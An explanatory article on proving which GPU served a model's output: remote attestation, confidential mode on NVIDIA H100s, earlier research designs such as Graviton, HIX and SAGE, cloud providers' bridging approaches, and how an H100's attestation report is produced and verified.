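# Proving which GPU produced a model's output, and what happens when a non-confidential GPU is substituted

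## Why a remote user cannot see which GPU answered

Most large language models run in data centres on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips suited to the models' repetitive arithmetic. Nothing in the text that a remote user receives identifies the chip that computed it. Some GPUs made since 2022 can sign a report on their own identity and state, and a user's software can require that report before it sends anything. Proving a machine's identity and state to a distant party in this way is called remote attestation.

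Suppose a hospital sends patient notes to a hosted model for summarising. The host (the company that owns and runs the physical server, and its software) has agreed to use an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, in confidential mode. This mode blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts data going in and out. If the host later moves the work to an H100 with confidential mode off, the summaries keep arriving and read the same as before.

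Outputs from confidential and non-confidential GPUs read the same because confidential mode controls who can see the data and does not change the model's arithmetic. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes running a program on a confidential GPU as identical, once set-up is complete, to running it on a regular one. The host can make the substitution without a second chip, because its software can switch the mode of any H100 in a server, and the change takes effect after a reset (Nertney, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, 2023).

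A user may also not be able to tell when a different kind of chip produces the answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, states that the company serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality of answers from all of them. Bugs changed some answers that summer, including one on the TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The earliest complaints were hard to tell from normal user feedback, and the company's own evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting. If the company had this much trouble detecting faults on its own servers, a user who sees only the text has little evidence of which chip produced it.

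Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, the covert replacement of the model itself, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's output from that of a quantized copy, which stores its numbers at lower precision to save memory. Accuracy stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Swapping only the GPU should be even harder to detect from the output, because the model stays the same.

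The most obvious motive for substituting a GPU is money. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median on-demand price in November 2026 at $5.45 per GPU-hour for chips released since 2024, $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023, and $1.06 for the legacy group. Because the index groups chips by age, the middle group includes both the H100 and the A100, which has no confidential mode. The figures therefore show what a host saves by using an older chip, but give little indication of how much confidential mode itself adds to the price.

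Scarcity may matter as much. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recorded a 40% rise in H100 rental prices in April 2026, along with a rush for GPUs at the cloud companies. Confidential capacity is even scarcer, because NVIDIA's confidential mode works only alongside a CPU with matching protections, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A host with a queue of requests could shorten it by sending some to ordinary servers, and may mean no harm by it.

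A host with worse motives wants to read the data on the GPU. With confidential mode off, its software can read all of the GPU's memory, including the prompts, the answers and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a user who wants to keep inputs and outputs secret and a model owner who wants to keep the weights and architecture secret, neither of whom wants to have to trust the other or the host. In the example, the hospital loses the secrecy of its notes and any assurance that nobody altered them on the way. The owner's loss lasts longer, since anyone who copies the weights once can keep running the model.

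### What the host controls inside the server

A cloud server usually runs several customers' work at once. A program called the hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. It also allocates memory, processor time and devices among them. The hypervisor belongs to the host, and on an ordinary server it can read everything in the virtual machines.

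A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip whose memory the host's software can neither read nor change. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are CPU features that put a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, creating a confidential VM. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds.

The GPU lies outside that boundary. It is a separate device, normally connected to the CPU by a link called PCIe, and a host can watch or tamper with traffic on that link. Encrypting the data protects it only on the link, because the GPU needs it in readable form. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size. Confidential mode therefore extends the protected area to the GPU. The confidential VM encrypts each piece of data and leaves it in a buffer that the host can see, and the GPU fetches it and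 decrypts it inside its own protected memory.

The confidential VM cannot determine from any of this which GPU it has, because the hypervisor, which is the party under suspicion, assigns the GPU. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting the properties of large models, therefore treats the link to the GPU as untrusted by default and requires the VM to obtain a signed token from the GPU about its configuration. The remote user can observe even less than the VM, since they see only a network connection.

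Customers who rent a whole GPU do not find it much easier to verify which one they are using. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) says that such a tenant typically gets a model name, a region and a price, all reported by the provider. Many of the consumer and workstation GPUs on rental marketplaces offer no manufacturer's attestation that the tenant could use to check this information.

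### The parts of an attestation

Attestation lets a remote user rely on a signed report instead of the host's word. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles. The attester is the machine being examined. Its signed report about itself is called evidence, or often a quote when it comes from a CPU. A verifier, either a program on the user's side or a service that the chip's manufacturer runs, checks the evidence and issues a result. The relying party acts on that result. In the hospital's case, the relying party is the software holding the patient notes. For a model's owner, it is typically a key server, which releases the key to the encrypted weights only after a good result.

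An exchange runs roughly like this. The verifier picks a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the GPU. The GPU puts the nonce into a report together with measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of such things as its firmware, and signs the report with a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier then makes several checks:

- The nonce in the report is the one it sent, so the report is not an old copy.
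- The signature leads back to the manufacturer through a certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder; a higher certificate vouches for the chip's own, and the topmost belongs to the manufacturer.
- The manufacturer has not revoked any certificate in the chain.
- The measurements match the reference values, the manufacturer's signed list of correct ones.

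The nonce shows only that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose that number. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the measurements in the report may be older, since a device can take them at startup and sign them much later.

A report from the GPU alone is also not enough, because the prompt passes through the CPU too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual solution for the generation of chips after the H100, in which the relying party checks both a TDX quote covering the virtual machine and the GPU's own report. This process of checking CPU and GPU evidence together and giving one result is called composite attestation.

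Two valid reports can still come from two different servers. A host might run the work on an ordinary GPU and supply a borrowed report, meaning genuine evidence from a confidential GPU elsewhere. Binding defends against this by showing cryptographically that two pieces of evidence, or a piece of evidence and a network connection, belong to the same machine. Birkholz and colleagues write that evidence must be securely associated with the environment it describes, or a verifier may accept claims from a different, more trustworthy one.

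### Seven claims in one sentence

The statement "It came from an approved GPU" combines at least seven separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

| Claim | What a host could do if nobody checked it |
|---|---|
| Genuine make and model | Run the work on a cheaper chip under an approved chip's name |
| Confidential mode on | Use the right chip with its memory open to the hypervisor |
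| Approved firmware | Load an old version, properly signed, that has a known flaw |
| This particular unit | Use another chip of the same model that nobody has vetted |
| This site | Keep the chip in a building where the host can open the server |
| This program and model | Run other software, or a smaller model, on an approved chip |
| This response | Pass every check and then compute the answer somewhere else |

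The manufacturer's certificate is most useful for establishing a GPU's make and model, but it does not determine which unit a user should accept. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before they join its network. The company wants to admit only laptops it owns, so being healthy and of the right brand is not enough. Similarly, a relying party that cares about the individual GPU must keep a list of approved devices or have someone else keep one.

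A relying party has to check exactly which confidential-computing mode an H100 is in, because there are three: on, off and developer mode. Developer mode follows the same workflow as the confidential mode but disables security protections so that programmers can measure performance. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The signature shows where the firmware came from, but the relying party still has to decide which versions to accept.

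A CPU quote can identify the program without identifying the model, because it covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch, that software is a general loader, which fetches the weights afterwards and can serve many different models without being changed. Its measurement is therefore the same whichever model it loads. Something else has to identify the weights, such as a fingerprint that the loader computes and adds to the evidence.

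Ordinary attestation evidence does not include the hardware's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an operator can produce a valid attestation while secretly running the work on hardware under its own physical control. The attestation would be correct in every detail but would omit the fact that matters most to a user who had counted on a guarded data centre.

Evidence describes a machine at one moment, but the response arrives later, over a network that the host controls. To connect the two, the TEE can include a public key in its signed evidence, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. The user encrypts the prompt with that key so that only the TEE can decrypt it. On a server with a confidential VM, however, the private key is normally held on the CPU side. The user then knows which VM received the prompt, but relies on that VM's software to have checked the GPU before passing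 the prompt to it.

### Two kinds of host

How much a user can trust a signed report depends on what the host could do to the machine that signed it. The literature on confidential GPUs uses two relevant sets of assumptions about this, called threat models.

One way a host can attack is through software. It controls the hypervisor, the host operating system, the start-up firmware, the storage and the network. Gu and colleagues write that the host may flash new firmware onto a GPU, reassign it from one confidential VM to another, or detach and reattach it. Part of the difficulty is that a host needs many of these powers for the everyday administration of a data centre, and the same commands would carry out a substitution.

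In the other case, the host has physical access to the hardware. NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to withstand only some of the attacks this allows. Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic physical attacks" among the threats it should withstand, and give the example of interposers, devices that sit on a PCIe or memory connection and record what crosses it. "Sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening a chip's package to probe the connections inside. Other attacks fall between these two examples. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, list techniques such as reading secrets from a chip's power consumption, or disturbing its clock or voltage to cause an error the attacker can exploit, neither of which requires cutting the chip open.

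The right threat model depends on who the host is. *Proof of Cloud* treats the large cloud companies as trustworthy on this point because attacking their own data centres would damage their reputation. This argument from incentives is reasonable for a company with a reputation to protect, but it does not apply to an anonymous owner on a rental marketplace. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) presents a design for that setting. The design treats the infrastructure provider as untrusted, but it assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's protections hold and excludes side-channel leaks that the manufacturers' own threat models do not cover. Its security therefore still depends on the owner being unable to defeat the chips in the owner's possession.

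Both threat models assume that the manufacturer can be trusted, and Wang and Oswald add that the security of these environments is difficult to prove rigorously. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims only to restrict the platform owner's access until it is "not an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is economically viable depends on how much the prompts and weights are worth to the host.

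Neither threat model covers denial of service. A host can always unplug the GPU or block its report, and cryptography cannot prevent this. The relying party decides how its software responds. Software that fails closed stops when evidence is missing or cannot be checked, so the hospital gets no summary but does not send its notes. If the software fails open, it continues and sends the notes to whatever GPU the host has installed.

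## 2018 to 2022: shielding work on GPUs that could not identify themselves

NVIDIA's A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100, has no confidential mode and produces no signed report for a remote user to check. A confidential VM can still use an A100, and the CPU's quote for that VM is still valid. But the protection the quote describes ends when data leaves the VM for the GPU.

### Where the data leaves the CPU's protection

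If the hospital's notes arrive at a confidential VM with an A100 attached, the VM decrypts them and prepares them for the model inside its encrypted memory. The GPU needs the notes and the weights to run the model, so the driver, the software that operates the GPU, puts them in a buffer outside the encrypted memory, and the GPU copies them from there. The data in the buffer is unencrypted because an A100 has no protected way to agree on a key with the VM.

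*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) lists what a host can do from that point on. Its software can read or change the buffer. It can also read the GPU's memory directly, because the server maps that memory into its own address space. The host can alter the commands sent to the GPU, including the address of the program to run, so it can falsify an answer without changing the prompt. It can also start its own program on the GPU and give it access to the customer's memory. Data may remain readable after the job ends because, as Wang and Oswald point out, GPUs have historically lacked the safeguards that stop one program from reading what another left in memory.

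Encrypting the data before it enters the buffer does not solve this, because a program on the GPU would have to decrypt it, and the host could read the key from the GPU's memory.

### Graviton, HIX and HETEE

Researchers tried to shield GPU work at different points in the server. Volos and colleagues redesigned part of the GPU. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) introduced HIX, which changes the CPU's side and leaves the GPU unmodified. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) introduced HETEE, which adds a separate controller and leaves every chip unmodified.

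| Design | What it changed | What it still trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton | The GPU's command processor and its PCIe interface | The CPU and GPU packages, their firmware and the manufacturer's record of keys |
| HIX | The CPU's enclave instructions, its memory management and the top of the PCIe tree | The CPU package, the GPU card and everyone with physical access to the link between them |
| HETEE | No existing chip; it adds a controller board on the PCIe network | The controller, its software and the GPUs behind it |

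Graviton gives the GPU an identity. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip, and at every start the chip generates a second key and signs it with the first. A certificate authority checks that signature against the manufacturer's records. When a customer's program opens a protected session, it sends the GPU a public key. The GPU's command processor, which receives all instructions from the driver, returns a signed quote containing a fingerprint of the customer's key, the firmware version, a flag showing whether debugging is on, and a new session key encrypted so that only the customer can read it. The command processor then accepts only commands encrypted with the session key, and uses a counter to detect commands that the host drops, repeats or reorders.

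The host's driver still controls where data goes in the GPU's memory, but it can no longer change the memory mappings directly. It must send each change to the command processor, which records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page and blocks any attempt to map one customer's page into another's session. The GPU's memory doesn't need to be encrypted because the memory chips are in the same package as the processor, where their connections are extremely hard to tap.

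HIX blocks the routes to the GPU instead. It relies on SGX, an Intel feature that predates TDX and protects part of a program, called an enclave, rather than a whole virtual machine. Jang and colleagues moved the GPU driver into an enclave and added CPU instructions that reserve the GPU for it. The CPU then rejects any other software's attempt to reach the GPU's memory, and the PCIe hardware freezes its routing so the operating system cannot divert traffic. Before accepting work, the enclave checks the GPU's built-in start-up code and resets the chip to clear anything the host left there. With those routes closed, a key in the GPU's memory is safe from the host's software, and a program on the GPU can use it to decrypt the data.

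HIX's check on the GPU's start-up code is weaker evidence than a Graviton quote. The GPU holds no secret, so any device with a copy of the correct code would pass. The CPU confirms that the GPU is real hardware and not a software imitation, but Jang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the card and the link. HIX therefore better suits a customer who fears a compromised operating system than one who distrusts the server's owner.

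Neither group could manufacture the chips it had designed, so both emulated the new functions in software around real NVIDIA GPUs. Volos and colleagues measured slowdowns of 17% to 33% on machine-learning programs, and Jang and colleagues measured an average of about 26% on a standard set of GPU programs. Encrypting data sent to and from the GPU caused most of the slowdown in both. In HIX, adding two large matrices took up to 2.5 times as long as without protection, while multiplying them, which involves far more arithmetic per number transferred, took only about 6% longer.

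HETEE's controller assigns GPUs either to protected work or to the ordinary servers. Its prototype used a programmable chip as the controller and unmodified NVIDIA GPUs. An operator could add such a controller to existing servers, but a customer then has to trust another computer in the host's building.

Wu, Tian and Kim write in *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* that some GPU TEE designs are kept out of existing systems because they require hardware changes. NVIDIA eventually made changes of this kind in its H100. *SoK*, a survey of 51 accelerator TEEs by Wang, Huang and colleagues, puts the H100 in the same class as Graviton because both place the controls on the accelerator.

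### SAGE: testing a GPU against the clock

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, tried to establish trust in an ordinary A100 with software alone. Their verifier runs in an SGX enclave on the same server as the GPU, and a remote user first checks that enclave through normal CPU attestation. The verifier then tests the GPU as follows:

1. It copies a small program, the verification function, into the GPU's memory.
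2. It sends an unpredictable challenge and notes the time.
3. Thousands of threads on the GPU read the function's own code in an order that depends on the challenge, and mix what they read into a running checksum. They also mix in the addresses they are reading from. The function uses the current checksum to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs.
4. The GPU combines the threads' results and returns one checksum.
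5. The verifier calculates the same checksum on the CPU. It accepts the GPU only if the value is right and arrived within the time limit.
6. The GPU and the verifier agree on an encryption key.
7. The verification function computes a fingerprint of the customer's program for the verifier to check, and then starts that program directly.

The sixth step must work without any secret stored in the GPU. The verifier picks a random number *a* and computes a public value *g^a*, as in a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. It hashes that value twice and sends the result as the challenge, which commits the verifier to *g^a* before the GPU starts work. The GPU uses the finished checksum as a short-lived password to authenticate its reply. An attacker who works out the checksum later cannot use it, because both sides have already committed to the values they then reveal. A formal proof of the exchange depends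 on the checksum staying secret for that short time.

The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and accepted that about one honest run in 200 would fail and need repeating. They then added a single no-op instruction to the checksum loop. The fastest altered run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

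A slower chip should fail because the function occupies every multiprocessor on the A100 and runs at 99% of its peak rate, leaving almost no spare capacity. Software imitating the GPU would miss the time limit by much more, since the verifier's own calculation of the same checksum took 21.6 seconds on a server with AMD processors and 102 seconds on the Intel machine.

The customer's program runs at full speed after the test. Multiplying two 6,400 by 6,400 matrices took 215 million clock cycles with or without SAGE, although SAGE's checksum took about 757 million cycles beforehand. Because SAGE doesn't use a key stored in the chip, an attacker has none to extract, but SAGE also cannot distinguish one A100 from another.

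The timing result is less secure than it looks, because Ivanov and colleagues ran the added-instruction test only on a version without the self-rewriting instructions. Those instructions defend against a host that runs an altered copy of the function while computing the checksum over the original. Including them cut the GPU's utilisation to 75%, which leaves an attacker capacity to hide extra work. The A100 has no command to clear its instruction cache, so the loop had to grow until it overflowed the cache, and the chip spent much of its time waiting for instructions. Another version restored full utilisation, but Ivanov and colleagues judged it impractical because its checksum took the verifier more than eight minutes on the AMD server and 39 on the Intel one.

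A host could also break several of SAGE's assumptions:

- **Clock speed.** The verifier must know the GPU's exact model and clock speed. The extra instruction slowed the checksum by only 0.7%, so a host that ran the chip 1% faster than the verifier expected could hide it.
- **No faster chip within reach.** The test has to run on the fastest GPU in the server. A host could instead forward the challenge to a faster one elsewhere, and Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the test until the network delay gives this away. At the length they timed, a chip 10% faster would save about 45 milliseconds, far more than a message needs to cross a data centre.
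- **An honest driver.** SAGE trusts the GPU's driver and supporting software, both of which run outside the enclave. A host with full control of the operating system can replace them.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend when the customer distrusts the host. SAGE provides stronger evidence that timing can expose a slower chip than it does that timing can secure a rented one. Later work that checks hardware by its behaviour mostly applies statistical tests to a model's outputs.

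### Attaching an ordinary accelerator to a CPU enclave

More simply, cloud companies can isolate the accelerator themselves and ask customers to trust the isolation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this bridging. The accelerator, which either has no confidential features or does not use them, becomes an extension of the CPU's TEE. They warn that the method is "not airtight" because data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted.

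Bridging can take two forms. In one, the CPU or the hypervisor lets only the TEE reach the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores for that purpose. In the other, the whole virtual machine (VM) counts as the TEE, and the accelerator belongs to it. The second form is easier to build, but a flaw anywhere in the VM's operating system can expose the data. Both forms need further protection on the accelerator, including isolated and encrypted memory. Its debugging tools and performance counters must also be switched off because they could leak what it is processing.

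Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines such a system, which the company describes as early research. The server that first receives a prompt decrypts it, processes it and re-encrypts it before passing it on. On the server that runs the model, only a small loader program in its own virtual machine handles decrypted prompts and weights. The loader accepts only accelerator programs that several engineers have reviewed. A trusted platform module (TPM) records each stage of the computer's start-up, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if that record is correct. Methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator are not yet well established, so Anthropic relies on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building.

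That trust also covers the accelerator's identity, because a TPM's record of the VM's software does not show whether the provider has attached a different device.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers the whole-VM form. Its Nitro System, which combines a hypervisor with dedicated hardware, gives Amazon's staff no way to log in to a customer's virtual machine. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), AWS extended this promise to data on its own Trainium and Inferentia chips and on several families of GPU machine. AWS (2025) added attestation for machines with AI chips and GPUs. The customer records the measurements of an approved system image, and AWS's key service can refuse to release a key to any machine whose measurements differ. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, this proves which software, drivers and start-up process are running, but the description doesn't mention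 a report from the accelerator.

AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that the Nitro hypervisor signs the evidence. The values for the earliest start-up code, which AWS controls, never change, so the host attests to itself. This helps a customer who trusts AWS but wants protection from the customer's own administrators, and is much less useful to one who suspects AWS. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists Trainium 2 and the P5 family, which uses H100s, but not the P4 family, which uses A100s, although the promise about staff access covers P4.

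Outside review can make the provider's claims more credible. The consultancy NCC Group reviewed Nitro's security claims in 2023. AWS (2026) also lists a new component with a mathematical proof that it keeps virtual machines isolated from each other. The proof reduces the risk of a flaw in the code, but a remote customer still has to trust AWS to run that code.

Google uses a more elaborate version for Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on private data from users' devices. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes confidential VMs on AMD processors connected to a "hardened TPU platform" with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". The TPU servers allow no command-line access and must pass attestation before they receive data. However, Google's own systems check the attestation evidence against internal reference values. At launch in November 2025, the user's device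 relied on the result without seeing the TPU's evidence, though Google planned to let outside experts inspect it.

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed Google's system for NCC Group. They found that it strongly protected data against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose the data by authorising a modified server. They considered this unavoidable, because the hardware has to process readable data and users must trust whoever built it. Google both builds and hosts the TPU, as Amazon does with Trainium, so even if users could check a report signed by such a chip, the signature would come from the host. When an NVIDIA GPU runs in another company's data centre, the manufacturer is not the host, so a signed report can give the user evidence that does not depend on the host's word.

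## 2022 to 2024: GPUs that sign a report on their own state

NVIDIA's H100 added a protected key exchange with the confidential VM and a signed report from the GPU, both of which the A100 lacked. The chip reached the market in late 2022, but the software for its confidential mode did not arrive until July 2023, according to Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company. Nertney and Mandakolathur date general access to February 2024.

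NVIDIA and Microsoft had tried a partial version first. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) describes a limited preview on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2022 that set aside a protected region in an A100's memory. The preview shielded the customer's data on the GPU but not the programs running there, and it offered only partial attestation of the GPU. The H100 belongs to the next generation, which NVIDIA calls Hopper.

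### From power-on to a signed report

To prepare an H100 for confidential work, the hospital's host first writes the mode to a small memory chip on the GPU card, which keeps its contents without power, and then resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware erases any data the last customer left behind, including encryption keys, and sets up a firewall before opening the PCIe link. The host cannot change the mode again without another reset, which would also erase the hospital's data.

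This works only if the firmware is genuine, so the GPU starts in stages, each of which checks NVIDIA's signature on the next. The process is called secure boot. NVIDIA has published little about how it works, and Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced it together from patents, talks and the messages that NVIDIA's driver exchanges with the chip. They give this order:

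1. Permanent code in the chip checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). On some boards, a separate security chip checks it too.
2. The FSP checks the first piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The driver in the confidential VM supplies this firmware.
3. That first piece checks and loads the rest of the GSP's firmware.
4. The GSP starts SEC2, a processor that handles much of the work specific to confidential mode. This last handover happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

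Secure boot keeps unauthorised firmware off the GPU, but a remote user also needs proof of which firmware started. As in Graviton, each chip uses a secret burned in during manufacture to certify a second key. On the H100, the secret is called the device identity key, and only SEC2 can read it. The secret and the permanent start-up code form the hardware root of trust, on which every later check depends. The GPU derives the second key, called the attestation key, from the secret and measurements of its firmware, so changing the measured firmware changes the attestation key.

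The driver then contacts the GPU through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol for authenticating a device and setting up an encrypted channel to it. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to derive the same master secret without sending it across the PCIe link. To request evidence, a verifier gives the driver a nonce, which the driver passes to the GPU in an SPDM request for measurements. The GPU then puts the nonce and the measurements into one report and signs it with the attestation key, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI inside CPU and GPU TEEs.

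It is not certain which of the GPU's processors writes the report. Gu and colleagues say it is SEC2, based on NVIDIA's patents, but note that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud said it was the FSP. Both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, so the answer makes no difference to security.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash. It also has a block of plain information that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU card. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the measurements cover the firmware from the card, the small programs that the driver loads onto the GPU's internal processors, and factory settings such as whether debugging is possible. They also cover the state of the PCIe firewall and the confidential-computing policy in force. Some of these values stay fixed for a whole session, while others can change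 after start-up. A user can request a new report at any time, for example to check for changes during a long job.

### How the verifier checks the report

The verifier starts with a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and device identity. The driver supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate, which is self-signed. A compromised driver could therefore deliver a false root with a false chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy of NVIDIA's.

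It then queries NVIDIA's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service to check whether any of the certificates has been revoked. This query includes its own nonce so that the host can't replay a response it saved before NVIDIA revoked a certificate.

If the chain passes, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature and nonce. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report.

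To check the measurements, the verifier next reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads the reference values for those versions. NVIDIA publishes these values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, with separate files for the driver and the VBIOS. Each file has its own certificate chain, which the verifier checks before using the contents. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows that anyone can query the service that provides these files. Driver files have names such as "NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05", and the service also has files for NVIDIA's network cards and switches.

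The verifier merges the two files into one list and compares each measurement in the report with the values allowed for it. If all of them match, the verifier reports success, and the user can set the GPU to "ready", which allows programs to run on it. Gu and colleagues describe this final step as the user's choice, so the protection depends on software in the VM that holds the work back until the result arrives.

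NVIDIA's attestation service returns its result as a signed token containing a list of statements called claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists claims for the overall result, the nonce, the GPU's model and unique identifier, its driver and VBIOS versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. Separate claims record the individual checks, so a relying party can distinguish a reference file that failed to download from a measurement that did not match.

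No claim in the list explicitly identifies the confidential-computing mode, although Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state that the GPU's report records it. A relying party should therefore check how its verifier treats developer mode before assuming that a successful result rules it out.

### When one measurement fails

A measurement can fail even when no one has tampered with the GPU. Some Hopper GPUs develop a faulty memory channel, which NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off by programming a fuse. The GPU still works normally, but the repair changes a hardware property that attestation checks, and NVIDIA warns that drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate.

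Imagine that the hospital's host has installed a repaired H100 with driver 550.90.07, one of the versions affected. The check might go as follows:

1. The certificates lead back to NVIDIA, and the revocation service reports all of them as good.
2. The nonce matches and the signature is valid.
3. The verifier downloads the reference files for driver 550.90.07 and the card's VBIOS, and their signatures are valid too.
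4. The comparison reaches record 12 (a number chosen for illustration). The reference file allows one hash there, and the report contains another.
5. Every other comparison succeeds, but the claim for the measurements reads "fail" and the overall result is false.

If the hospital's software fails closed, it sends no notes, even though the GPU is genuine and nobody has tampered with it.

A mismatched hash shows that something changed, but not the cause. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's claims includes each mismatched record's number and its expected and actual values, so an engineer would at least know to look at record 12. The claims listed for version 3.0 don't include these details.

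NVIDIA recommends upgrading the driver. Until then, it suggests that customers use its advisory to confirm to their security teams that the failure has a known, harmless cause. This is reasonable for a GPU with a documented repair, but an operator who attributes every failure to memory repairs would also accept a GPU whose settings someone had deliberately changed. Configuring the verifier to skip record 12 carries the same risk, because it would hide any other change that record covers.

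Certificates can also produce ambiguous results. The token includes a warning claim when NVIDIA has revoked a certificate with the reason "CERT_HOLD", which in certificate systems normally means a temporary suspension. The relying party needs a policy on whether to wait or refuse.

### Local checking and NVIDIA's remote service

A customer can run these checks inside the confidential VM or send the evidence to NVIDIA. A local verifier does the comparison itself but still contacts NVIDIA for reference values and revocation status. For remote verification, a local tool only collects the evidence. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service then fetches the reference values, calls the revocation service and issues the token, according to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA.

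NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks remote verification as more secure than local verification. The main benefit for the hospital is that NVIDIA signs the token, and the hospital can check that signature directly. A local verifier runs on the host's server, so the hospital can rely on its result only after confirming, through the CPU's quote, that the VM is running the right program. NVIDIA also runs the remote service in an attested enclave, which gives some protection against tampering with the verifier.

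Both arrangements depend on NVIDIA for the certificates, the reference values and the revocation status, so a customer who distrusts NVIDIA gains little independence by checking locally. The remote service also collects the user's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, so NVIDIA can tell which GPU someone is attesting and roughly where the request came from. NVIDIA offers a research and development version of its attestation services as well, but the terms of that version forbid use in production.

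### What confidential mode closes off

The host can read and change the H100's memory and control registers (the settings that govern the chip) when confidential mode is off. Turning the mode on makes a firewall block the host's access to protected memory, which is most of the total, and hide nearly all the registers.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space from the host, four bytes at a time. With the mode off, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, returned a non-zero value. Those fields may be harmless, since the host needs some access to manage the card, but NVIDIA has not published what they do. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them.

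NVIDIA's descriptions of developer mode differ. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list its protections as off, but Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption stays on and that only the performance counters become available. Even if the second description is right, the mode is unsuitable for patient notes because the counters can reveal what a program is doing, which is why NVIDIA disables them in full confidential mode.

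### Forty-four keys and six data paths

The firewall also blocks the normal route by which the CPU writes to the GPU's memory. Data instead goes through shared buffers, encrypted with keys that the driver and the GPU derive from their master secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 such keys on an H100. Six protect exchanges with the GSP, six protect those with SEC2, and the other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move bulk data. Each engine has four keys because it uses separate keys for each direction and for traffic from the system's drivers and the user's programs.

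As in Graviton, a counter guards against repeated messages. Here it feeds into the encryption, so an old copy no longer decrypts correctly.

The keys serve six paths, which Gu and colleagues examined by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers and inspecting the shared buffers.

| Path | What it carries | What remained exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| GSP commands | Management commands from the driver, and the replies | Message headers and queue positions; by changing them, the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
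| GSP memory transfers | Data that the driver reads from or writes to protected GPU memory | The duration of each transfer, which hints at its size |
| Memory faults | Records of programs' invalid memory accesses | The fact that a new fault has occurred |
| Unified memory | Data that moves automatically between CPU and GPU memory | Queue positions and completion signals on the SEC2 channel |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase memory after use | The commands, which are signed but not encrypted, and the completion signals |
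| CUDA | The user's data, including prompts and weights, and the programs that process it | Unknown |

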